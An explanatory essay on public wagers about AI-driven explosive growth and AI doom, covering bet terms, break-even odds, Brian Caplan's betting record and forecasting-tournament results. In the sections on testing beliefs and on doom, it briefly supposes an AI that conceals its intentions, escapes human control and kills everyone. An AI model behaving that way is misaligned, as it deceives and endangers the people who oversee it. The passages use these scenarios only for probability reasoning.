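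Karnofsky's target is a level of output rather than a burst of growth. Output would reach four times its 2024 level by 2044 if it grew by an average of 7.2 percent a year, but only 1.8 times at 3 percent. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period.

In the 2026 bet, MacAskill stakes $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, and Albanie and Cohen each stake $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho. Cowen's complaint that small bets are a kind of cheering for a team is hard to apply to Ho, who could lose $200,000. Tabarrok wrote in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) that he saw a genuine disagreement with no bullshit on either side, and that he would side with Moll.

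The terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) don't require anyone to put money in escrow, so the bettors avoid the cost of collateral and rely on each other's reputations. Since nobody pays in advance, interest rates also affect the odds much less than in a prepaid bet.

### Guarding against false wins

Growth can look explosive when an economy is only recovering. Suppose American output per head falls from 100 to 85 in a slump and returns to 100 a year later. It has grown by almost 18 percent but is no higher than before the slump. The 2026 terms exclude such recoveries by comparing each quarter with the highest level reached at least a year earlier, so output would have to reach 115 for MacAskill to win. Barnett's bets also measure growth from an earlier peak. But this rule can occasionally deny the fast-growth side a deserved win. If AI raised output from 85 to 112 in a year,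 MacAskill would not win despite growth of 32 percent.

MacAskill wanted only humans to count as "heads". If statisticians counted AIs as part of the population, the economy could double while output per head stayed flat. Under the agreed terms, the bettors will use the human population whatever the official statistics do. The terms don't cover a fall in that population. If a pandemic killed a fifth of Americans but machines limited the fall in total output to 5 percent, output per head would rise by about 19 percent and the fast-growth side would win.

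Official statistics might also miss much of what machines produce. Karnofsky gave the example of AIs that make huge amounts of stuff for their own purposes, perhaps in outer space, without enriching humans or attacking them. Caplan promised to count such production even if statisticians left it out. He will judge whether it is plausible that world output met either condition in at least one year. That standard is generous to Karnofsky, but Caplan has $5,000 at stake in the bet he is judging. He wrote that he was humbled by Karnofsky's trust. If either man dies or becomes incapacitated, the financial stakes are void, but a backup judge, with Tabarrok first in line, will still name a winner.

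Barnett's bet with Sanders has a more objective safeguard. Barnett also wins if the world's yearly consumption of primary energy (fuels and other energy sources before conversion) exceeds its earlier peak by more than 30 percent. This is a safeguard because machines that economists overlooked would still need power. Caplan's version of the bet leaves this condition out, so Caplan got the same 4:1 odds as Sanders with one fewer way to lose.

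The 2026 bet depends on the official American figures, which are harder to dispute but will probably miss some of what Karnofsky had in mind. These figures weight each product by how much people spend on it. If AI doubled the output of products that make up 10 percent of spending, while their share stayed the same and nothing else changed, measured output would rise by only about 8 percent. For a 15 percent rise, those products would have to make up about a fifth of spending.

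The bettors also planned for revisions, since first estimates of output are often wrong. If an estimate shows growth between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, they will wait for the government's third estimate for that quarter. Once the bet is settled, later revisions can't reopen it. A neutral arbiter would settle disputes, for example if the government stopped publishing the figures.

Barnett set up a Manifold question, *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, to go with his bet against Caplan. Its deadline is 2043 in the title but 2040 in the rules, and Barnett reserves the right to exclude data sources he considers unreliable. The deadline in Caplan's published terms for the bet is 2043, and that date presumably decides who gets the money.

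Any threshold is arbitrary, however the bet is worded. MacAskill would lose if American output per head grew by 14 percent a year for seven years, even though it would reach two and a half times its starting level. Barnett would not win even if world output grew by 25 percent a year for a decade, to more than nine times its starting level. Karnofsky would win long before that, because his bet counts accumulated growth. He could still lose by a tiny margin, and one reader hoped that output would reach exactly 3.99 times its 2024 level, just short of his threshold.

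In the economic model in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, world output grows by 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks. East Asian economies grew about that fast at their peak. Growth at that rate in the United States would still fall short of MacAskill's threshold, although a model of the whole world is only a rough guide to one country.

### The value of a dollar after a boom

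Someone who bets on explosive growth can collect her winnings, but she may not need them much. As before, let *w* be the value of a dollar if she wins, relative to its value if she loses. At odds of 4:1, her break-even probability is

*p* = 1/(1 + 4*w*).

At 4:1 odds, someone betting on explosive growth breaks even at a probability of 20 percent if a dollar is worth the same either way. If a dollar is worth half as much after such growth, *w* is 0.5 and she needs to think the growth is at least 33 percent likely. If it is worth a tenth as much, she needs 71 percent. Better odds can make up for this loss of value, which they could not do in the case of extinction, where *w* was zero. At 8:1, for example, a bettor whose winnings are worth half as much breaks even at 20 percent again.

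The same arithmetic favours the sceptic, who pays only in the richer future. If a dollar is worth half as much to him after a boom, he gains on average from a 4:1 bet as long as he thinks the chance of a boom is below 33 percent. Someone who puts that chance at 25 percent should therefore take Moll's side, even though the odds imply only 20 percent.

In the 2026 bet, *w* might not be as low as half. That bet settles as soon as official figures show 15 percent growth, when the average American might be only 15 percent richer than a year before. If the value of a dollar falls in proportion to income, the break-even probability is about 22 percent. It is higher if the winner expects the boom to continue and make her much richer.

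Her own income also matters more than the national average. AI might double output but put her out of work, and a dollar could then be worth more to her after the boom. If it were worth twice as much, she would break even at 11 percent. A translator worried about her job could sensibly take MacAskill's side as insurance. An employee who holds a lot of AI shares might need to be much more confident before taking it.

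Moll and MacAskill adjust their stakes for consumer prices, so the winner can buy as much as she expected, but those purchases still matter little to someone who is already rich. Caplan and Barnett tied their stakes to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, because Caplan thought $2,000 would be a trivial sum in 2043 if Barnett was right. Suppose a boom makes Barnett twice as rich as he would otherwise be, so that each dollar is worth half as much to him. If the boom also doubles share prices, his prize doubles and his break-even probability returns to 20 percent. If it doesn't raise share prices, he needs 33 percent, and if it makes them five times as high, he needs only 9 percent.

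Karnofsky could win in a future where money is worth much less to him or in one where it is worth much more. Suppose world output would otherwise double by 2044, his income rises and falls in proportion to output, and a dollar is worth less to him the richer he is, also in proportion. If output quadruples instead, he is twice as rich as he would have been and a dollar is worth half as much to him. If that were the only way he could win, it would need a probability of 29 percent for him to break even. If output halves, he is a quarter as rich as he would have been and a dollar is worth four times as much, so the same calculation gives only 5 percent. This assumes Caplan could still pay, which may be optimistic after such a catastrophe.

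### MacAskill's payment to charity

If the fast-growth side wins, Albanie and Cohen will get cash, but Moll will send the $40,000 he owes MacAskill to a charity that works on AI safety or other threats to humanity's survival. The suggested charities include METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI. Under the terms, Moll will direct the money to "a charity he chooses", where "he" could mean either Moll or MacAskill.

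MacAskill values the payment for the good it does, so his *w* doesn't depend on how rich he has become. It is the value of a dollar given to AI safety during a boom relative to a dollar he would otherwise lose to Moll. If explosive growth made the danger urgent while safety researchers were short of money, the donated dollar might be worth twice as much, and he would break even at 11 percent. If rich donors had already given the field plenty of money by then, it might be worth only a quarter as much, and he would break even at 50 percent.

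The timing could matter even more, as it did for Colbourn. MacAskill's charity gets nothing until the economy has taken off, and by then some of the most important decisions may already have been made.

Donating the winnings makes it harder to accuse MacAskill of betting out of greed, but it also makes his beliefs harder to infer from the odds. On the website Long Bets, which gwern described in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, the winner of every bet has to give the money to charity. Both sides stake the same amount, and a fund invests the stakes if the bet lasts at least two years. MacAskill's bet is less symmetrical, because he pays Moll $10,000 in cash if he loses.

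### DeBoer's offer to Scott Alexander

In February 2026, deBoer offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that the American economy would still be normal on 14 February 2029. He chose economic statistics because he thought people could keep redefining terms such as AGI. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists his 17 conditions, all of which must hold for him to win. For example, unemployment must be no higher than 18 percent, and output must be no more than 30 percent below or 35 percent above its February 2026 level.

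These ranges are so wide that deBoer could win even in a very abnormal economy. Output could fall by a quarter and unemployment could reach 17 percent without making him lose the bet. He said he had struggled to set limits that would keep him from losing because of a disaster unrelated to AI, since unemployment had been around 15 percent only about five years earlier for other reasons.

DeBoer could also lose in an ordinary economy. One condition is that no single occupational category in the official statistics loses half its jobs. The economist Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, pointed out that some tiny category might shrink from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. Traders on Manifold disagreed about whether "category" meant broad groups of occupations or narrow ones such as interpreters and translators. zeshen, in *zeshen's Shortform*, would have taken deBoer's side on every condition except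 this one.

Manifold traders gave deBoer a 61 percent chance of winning in late February. Kling gave him about 60 percent, though he expected many or all of the limits to be broken within six or eight years. In April, on Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal*, the price for the condition about job categories was 71 percent. If each of the 17 conditions independently had a 90 percent chance of holding, deBoer would win 17 percent of the time. His overall chance can be much higher because the conditions aren't independent, and a disruption big enough to break one would probably break several.

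Alexander declined the three-year version. According to *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, he replied that his median date for AGI was in the early 2030s and that AGI might then take a few years to affect the economy this much. He was willing to make the same bet for 2036. TBPN's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview with deBoer on 18 February, describes the bet as unsettled and reports that deBoer saw the longer period as a retreat. The two men don't seem to have agreed on terms since.

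Alexander's answer was consistent with the forecasts he published later. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) gave a 25 percent chance that AI would be able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2034. Someone with those beliefs could expect enormous changes and still think it was a bad idea to take an even-money bet ending in early 2029. DeBoer's challenge applies better to people who say the upheaval is only a year or two away.

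### Which beliefs growth bets can test

A bet on growth jointly tests whether AI will become very capable, whether businesses will adopt it quickly, and whether governments will let them. Caplan's argument about building permits doesn't require AI to be weak. If he beats Barnett, it might be because AI never learned to replace workers, because regulators kept it out of most workplaces, or because people who feared doom persuaded governments to slow AI down. Barnett made an exception for that last case when he argued for explosive growth.

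A bet on unemployment differs from a bet on growth, because someone could expect explosive growth and still bet against mass unemployment. In *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*, Grilo bet that American unemployment would be below 8 percent in 2027. Thomas Kwa, a commenter, thought Grilo had the better side, because unemployment of 8 percent or more would require AI to replace people faster than they could find other jobs in a booming economy.

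Growth bets are least useful for testing a belief in sudden doom. Suppose a pessimist considers 100 equally likely futures up to the end of 2033. In 40 of them, an AI conceals its intentions and kills everyone before any boom. Growth explodes in another 10, and the other 50 are ordinary. The 2026 bet would be settled only in the 60 futures with survivors, and the fast-growth side would win 10 of those, or 17 percent. Since that is less than 20 percent, she should bet with Moll if a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not growth explodes. A sceptic who put explosive growth at 17 percent and saw no danger would make the same bet.

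Another pessimist might also expect doom in 40 of the 100 futures, but think a boom will come first and last long enough for the bet to be settled. She expects the fast-growth side to win in 50 futures, so she should gladly bet with MacAskill, provided she would have time to use the money. The two women should bet on opposite sides even though they agree on the probability of doom.

If there has been no boom by 2034, the second pessimist should at least push back her dates for doom, because she expected a boom first. The first pessimist would have less reason to change her mind, because she never expected a boom to come before doom.

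Karnofsky's bet covers part of this gap, since he wins if a catastrophe halves world output but leaves people alive to pay him. But a nuclear war unrelated to AI could also halve output, so winning this way wouldn't show that he had been right about AI. Extinction would reduce human output to zero, which would meet his condition for a famine, but he and Caplan would both be dead and their stakes would be void.

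## What the bets show about forecasting skill

Caplan's doubts about AI carry unusual weight because of his betting record. Caplan (2016) counted nine wins, no losses and 13 open bets that April. He won his 20th bet on January 1, 2020, and Caplan (2020) repeated his earlier claim that someone who wins 10 bets out of 10 "almost certainly has superior knowledge and judgment". When Caplan (2020) announced a 21st win that August, he asked what would confirm a bettor's "superior sagacity" if such a streak didn't. Exact later counts are hard to find, but Metaculus still described his record as unbroken in January 2025.

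He qualified the boast by saying that he expected to lose eventually, because he meant to go on betting. He also admitted that he had not foreseen the pandemic, the global shutdown or the stock market's full recovery.

In a post on Econlib, Sumner called the record truly extraordinary. The odds against calling 20 coin tosses in a row are more than a million to one. America has tens of millions of investors, so a few dozen might be that lucky in the stock market, but very few public intellectuals publish 20 bets on politics and economics. Sumner would have taken Caplan's side of most of the bets, and thought he would have won about 16.

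### How safe the bets were

The coin-toss comparison is accurate only if Caplan had an even chance of winning each bet. If his chances were better than that, he was far more likely to win them all.

| Chance of winning each bet | Chance of winning 21 in a row |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2.1 million |
| 80% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 11% |
| 95% | 34% |
| 99% | 81% |

If Caplan's bets were independent and his average chance of winning was below about 87 percent, he had less than a 5 percent chance of winning them all. So the bets were probably very safe. That could be because he knew a lot, or because he picked easy bets.

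At least one of Caplan's wins was a safe bet, judging by its odds. According to his *My Complete Bet Inventory*, in 2007 he staked $200 against $1 that Ron Paul, a Republican congressman, would not be the next president. He had to be more than 99.5 percent sure to expect a profit, and he won $1. This win counts as much as any other in the tally. His 21st win, a bet that Elizabeth Warren would not be elected president in 2020, was at 2:1, so he had to be at least 67 percent sure.

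Sumner thought the average odds were close to even. If the other 19 bets were all at even odds, and the odds on every bet were fair, Caplan would have had about one chance in 790,000 of winning all 21. We can therefore be confident that he judged these questions better than the people who bet against him.

But Caplan chose the people he bet against. Richard Hanania commented on Sumner's post that beating a market or an expert consensus at even odds would be impressive, but that searching online for the dumbest-looking predictions to bet against is less so. According to another reader, a pundit gets attention with a striking but vague forecast, Caplan asks for a measure and a date, and the forecast becomes more modest as they settle the terms. Ted Sanders commented under Caplan's announcement of the bet with Yudkowsky that Caplan's skill lay in finding people to make bad bets.

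Sumner's guess of 16 wins allows a rough check. Someone who expects to win 16 of 20 bets has an average chance of 80 percent on each bet, and so at most a 1.2 percent chance of winning all 20 if the bets are independent. If Sumner was right about how hard the bets were, Caplan did much better than a well-informed colleague would have. But this is one economist's guess, made after he knew the results.

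Caplan's 2008 bet on petrol prices looks the most like skill. He bet $100 at even odds that American petrol would cost no more than $3 a gallon, in 2008 dollars, in the first week of 2018. One reader recalled his reasoning that the price rises slowly over the decades and that spikes settle back within a few years. Another remembered sensible people predicting in 2008 that petrol would stay above $4 from then on. Caplan won, but Sumner thought he might have lost without the fracking boom, so Caplan probably had some luck too.

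Caplan was luckier with the European Union. In 2008, he bet $100 at even odds that no member country with more than 10 million people would officially withdraw before 1 January 2020. Britain voted to leave in 2016 and left on 31 January 2020. A reader of Caplan's newsletter argued that he would have lost only on a technicality, because Caplan's opponent had expected the whole union to break up. That is a fair account of their disagreement, but if Britain had left a month earlier, Caplan's record would have been 19 wins and a loss, even though his understanding of Europe would have been the same.

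The tally also leaves out bets that are still open. Caplan's opponent conceded the Warren bet in August 2020, before the election, and Caplan added the win at once. His two likely losses, the exam bet and a bet on climate change, are taking longer to appear. In January 2020 a reader called the climate bet the only open one he wasn't on track to win, and the reader who defended his European win has since urged him to concede it. Caplan is free to wait for the deadlines. Even if both bets counted as losses, he would have won 21 of 23, or 91 percent, which is still very good.

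Caplan counted each bet once, even though several had more than one opponent. This avoids a problem one reader pointed out, that anyone could bet ten Austrian economists that the dollar wouldn't collapse and claim ten wins from one event. Some of Caplan's separate wins still had a common cause. He won a bet that unemployment would fall below 8 percent by mid-2015 and another that inflation wouldn't reach 10 percent before 2016, and both depended on a fairly normal recovery from the financial crisis. Sumner credits him with having the right model of the economy, which may well be deserved, but if the wins came from one model, they amount to fewer than 21 separate tests of his judgement.

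A perfect record can be a sign of too much caution. A reader told Caplan on Econlib in 2016 that someone who wins every bet has probably turned down many others he could have won. If each bet is $100 at even odds, a bettor who takes 21 bets with a 95 percent chance of winning each expects to make $1,890, while one who takes 100 bets with a 70 percent chance of winning each expects to lose about 30 but make $4,000. Caplan wanted to discredit foolish predictions, so he had good reason to prefer safe bets.

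### Betting against drama

Caplan bet on varied subjects, but he usually bet that something dramatic would not happen or that things would return to normal. For example, he bet that the dollar would hold its value, unemployment would come down, and the European Union would survive. Sumner and several readers thought he profited from other people giving recent events too much weight. Avoiding that mistake is a skill that evidently helps with more than one kind of question.

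There is some reason to expect that betting on a return to normal would work on AI, which also attracts vague predictions from excited people. But the bettor has to know what normal is. Caplan could judge that for petrol from decades of prices. AI test scores had been rising quickly for years, so "nothing unusual will happen" could mean that they would stop rising or that they would keep rising just as fast. Caplan's first 20 wins were on politics and economics, so they couldn't show whether he would choose the right forecast for AI.

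### Yudkowsky, Barnett and Christiano

People who took AI more seriously than Caplan made similar mistakes. Yudkowsky, one of the people most afraid of AI, lost two bets in 2016, each for several thousand dollars. He had bet that Donald Trump wouldn't become president and that AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, wouldn't beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. He noted that he had agreed with the superforecasters both times.

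In April 2022, Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu challenged a post that gave AI a more than 30 percent chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven milestones and bet that no more than one would happen by 2026. They also offered a second version with a 2030 deadline. A reader called Tomás B. took the first bet at $500 a side, and Nathan Helm-Burger took the second, putting up $1,500 against their $500.

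Three milestones were high scores on tests of exam questions in many subjects (MMLU), competition mathematics (MATH) and programming problems (APPS). A fourth was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. A fifth was a training run that cost $1 billion or used an equally extreme amount of computation. The last two were a robot that could reliably wash and put away dishes, and a Tesla that could drive 100,000 miles with less than one major mistake.

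Barnett conceded in March 2023, almost three years before the first deadline, and Besiroglu conceded that December. In a retrospective, Barnett said he was shocked by how poor his reasoning had been on almost every item. The computation used in the largest training runs was doubling every six months, fast enough to reach that milestone on time. He had read that MATH was very hard, but after downloading it he estimated that about 80 percent of the problems were routine. The previous best score, 6.9 percent, had come from a version of GPT-2, a small and already outdated model. 100,000 miles is less than most people drive in a lifetime. He still thought they had judged the dishwashing robot correctly, but none of the other milestones.

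The structure of the bet was also worse for Barnett and Besiroglu than it looked, because an even-money bet could favor the other side even if each of the seven milestones was unlikely. If each milestone independently had a 20 percent chance of happening by 2026, they would have had a 58 percent chance of winning. At 25 percent each, their chance would have fallen to 44 percent.

On the Manifold question *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett gave two reasons for the mistake: he had expected AI to develop more slowly than it did, and he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones. The second reason limits what we can learn from the result. In 2022 he wrote that he had mainly learned from the progress on MATH that the test was easy. One reader disagreed with him about MMLU, where 80 percent seemed hard to reach because ordinary people scored only about 35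 percent and experts about 90.

Several readers also complained that the bet didn't test the original claim. Someone who gave dangerous AI a 30 percent chance had no reason to take the 2030 version, because at its odds she would need to think there was a 75 percent chance of reaching at least two milestones. Barnett answered that his milestones were much easier than AGI, but if so, reaching two of them doesn't show that AGI is close.

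Yudkowsky did better in a disagreement with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave AI an 8 percent chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. They staked their reputations instead of money. Because 16 percent is twice 8 percent, an observer who had trusted them equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano if AI won gold. If it didn't, the observer would trust Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky (92/84).

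OpenAI announced a gold-level result in July 2025. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the model worked under the same time limits as human contestants, without tools or internet access. The exact terms of the bet were in some doubt. In a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano had argued that the AI had to exist before the contest, while Yudkowsky had earlier spoken of the end of 2025. The result was close enough to count as a win for Yudkowsky, though he too had thought it unlikely, at 16 percent. Christiano had warned that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully, so it would be reasonable not to update much.

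### Larger samples

Two or three bets reveal little about a person's forecasting skill, and bettors choose their questions and opponents. A tournament avoids some of these problems by asking everybody the same questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group assigned to what AI later achieved.

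| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less surprised than the superforecasters on all four. On the climate questions, both groups expected too much progress and the experts were further off, so the experts may not understand technology better. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air also fell far short of the forecasts, and the experts had been more optimistic. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own fields, which helped them with AI and hurt them with hydrogen.

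Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules. One was to predict no change, and the other was to extend the current trend. The no-change rule did well because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or things that change slowly. This supports Caplan's general approach, but someone who applied the rule to the Olympiad would have wrongly predicted that AI would still not have a gold medal.

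Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how well the best AI would do on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

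A reader pointed out that this section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had together solved three, though no leading model had solved more than one. Luck could explain this, but a model with a 14 percent chance of solving each problem would solve five or more only about 5 percent of the time.

Something similar happened in the spring of 2026, when the panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AI could complete tasks of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of December. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's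 Claude Mythos Preview.

People who expected rapid progress have a better record on such tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome from this, such as human extinction. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exact on a test of machine-learning research and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40 percent predicted, 40.7 percent achieved). The forecasts were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test and about 7 points too high on a software bug-fixing test.

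The survey's respondents had an easier job than the tournament's forecasters because they were looking one year ahead instead of about three. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. This makes sense if the two groups disagreed mainly about what high test scores lead to, not about how fast the scores would rise.

These misses are fairly strong evidence about future capabilities. A forecaster who has repeatedly underestimated AI's test results should raise her forecast for the next test, or at least start from the recent trend. She shouldn't assume that AI will beat every forecast, since the enthusiasts in Epoch AI's survey overestimated how well it would do on software bugs.

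### From test scores to economic growth

The economic implications of high scores are less clear. METR (2025) ran a small survey with the Forecasting Research Institute because people disagreed so much about how to interpret results on AI's ability to do AI research. Some thought automating such research would transform the economy, and others doubted it.

How much a sceptic should change her forecast depends on why she was sceptical. Suppose two economists in 2022 both thought there was a 20 percent chance that AI would be getting top marks in university exams by 2025. The first doubted explosive growth mainly because she doubted the technology. She put the chance of such growth within 20 years at 40 percent if AI got top marks and 5 percent if it didn't, or 12 percent overall. The second thought building permits were the bigger obstacle, and put the chance at 8 percent if AI got top marks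 and 5 percent if it didn't, or 5.6 percent overall. When AI gets top marks, the first economist should go from 12 percent to 40, and the second from 5.6 to 8.

Caplan has argued both that AI is probably another overhyped technology and that the difficulty of getting permits limits growth. The exam result should weaken the first argument but not the second. So he could reasonably raise his estimate of growth noticeably and still keep his side of the growth bets, which won't be settled until the 2040s.

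Barnett also treats exams and growth as separate questions. He wrote under his bet offer that, over about two years, his median date for an AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from around 2030 to 2025. His median date for an AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047, though he still expected regulation or war to cause long delays. In *Updating my AI timelines* (2022), he defined this transformation as world economic growth of more than 30 percent a year, and explained that he had also cut his estimate of the regulatory delay from 20 years to between 3 and 10. Some of the 23-year shift therefore came from expecting a shorter regulatory delay rather than more capable AI.

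Evidence from AI companies' revenue is mixed. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined yearly revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but revenue still grew almost fivefold in a year, when many respondents expected it to double or triple. Even some of the most enthusiastic forecasters underestimated how much customers would pay. But $30 billion is only about 0.1 percent of American output, and it could grow tenfold without bringing the economy anywhere near the growth that Barnett or MacAskill needs.

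The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has slightly raised its estimate of AI's importance. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Over nine months, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Someone who expects better AI test scores to lead to economic growth would consider this change far too small. A sceptic could reply that a small change was reasonable because the panel had learned a lot about AI's test performance but very little about its effect on the economy.

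### From test scores to doom

For doom to happen, AI must be capable, escape human control and then destroy humanity. Passing an exam is evidence of capability, but for many people, capability was never the main reason to doubt doom.

Suppose someone thinks AGI is 80 percent likely to arrive this century, roughly what the institute's experts and superforecasters believe. If she puts the risk of doom by 2100 at 4 percent, all of it from AGI, then learning that AGI is certain to arrive this century would raise her estimate to only 5 percent. It would go higher only if she also decided that AGI is more dangerous than she thought.

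A surprise about timing matters much more when there is a deadline. If a forecaster raises her chance of AGI before 2030 from 2 percent to 20, her chance of doom before 2030 should rise tenfold, even if she thinks AGI is no more dangerous than before. So faster progress matters more for Caplan's two doom bets, which end in 2030, than for whether AI will ever kill everyone. But if Caplan had put the chance of doom before 2030 at one in a million, a tenfold increase would only raise it to one in 100,000, and he could be just as happy to bet.

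Christiano said in advance that he thought a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to 40 percent, which doubles the odds. If he thought such AI had a one in five chance of leading to doom, his probability of doom by 2040 would rise from 5 percent to 8 percent.

Pessimists can argue that this is too little, because if AGI arrives sooner, people have less time to learn how to control it. The chance that it goes wrong should then rise along with the chance that it comes early. In *Updating my AI timelines*, Barnett says he thinks AI could well be dangerous long before it produces explosive growth, so a slow economy wouldn't be reassuring. Optimists can answer that people have lived with increasingly capable AI for several more years and have survived. That is some evidence that such systems are controllable, though not for someone who expects an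 AI to behave well until it is strong enough to defeat them.

Bets can also be used to judge the forecaster instead of the AI. Caplan dismissed the exams, explosive growth and doom in much the same way, so being wrong about the exams might make us trust him less on the others. His admirers could also cite his 21 wins as a reason to trust him on doom. The tournament is the best available test of both arguments, and it supports neither. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, including extinction. The sample is small and most of the questions weren't about AI, so a weak connection may have gone undetected. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

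Even people who agree that AI is dangerous can draw different conclusions from the same progress. In the discussion of the Olympiad bet, Christiano offered to bet on fast economic growth before the end of the world, giving more than a 25 percent chance to four consecutive years of growth above 10 percent before 2045. Yudkowsky would have won only once the end looked too close for those four years to happen first, and Christiano admitted that this was an unsatisfying way to settle a bet. They had also looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time.
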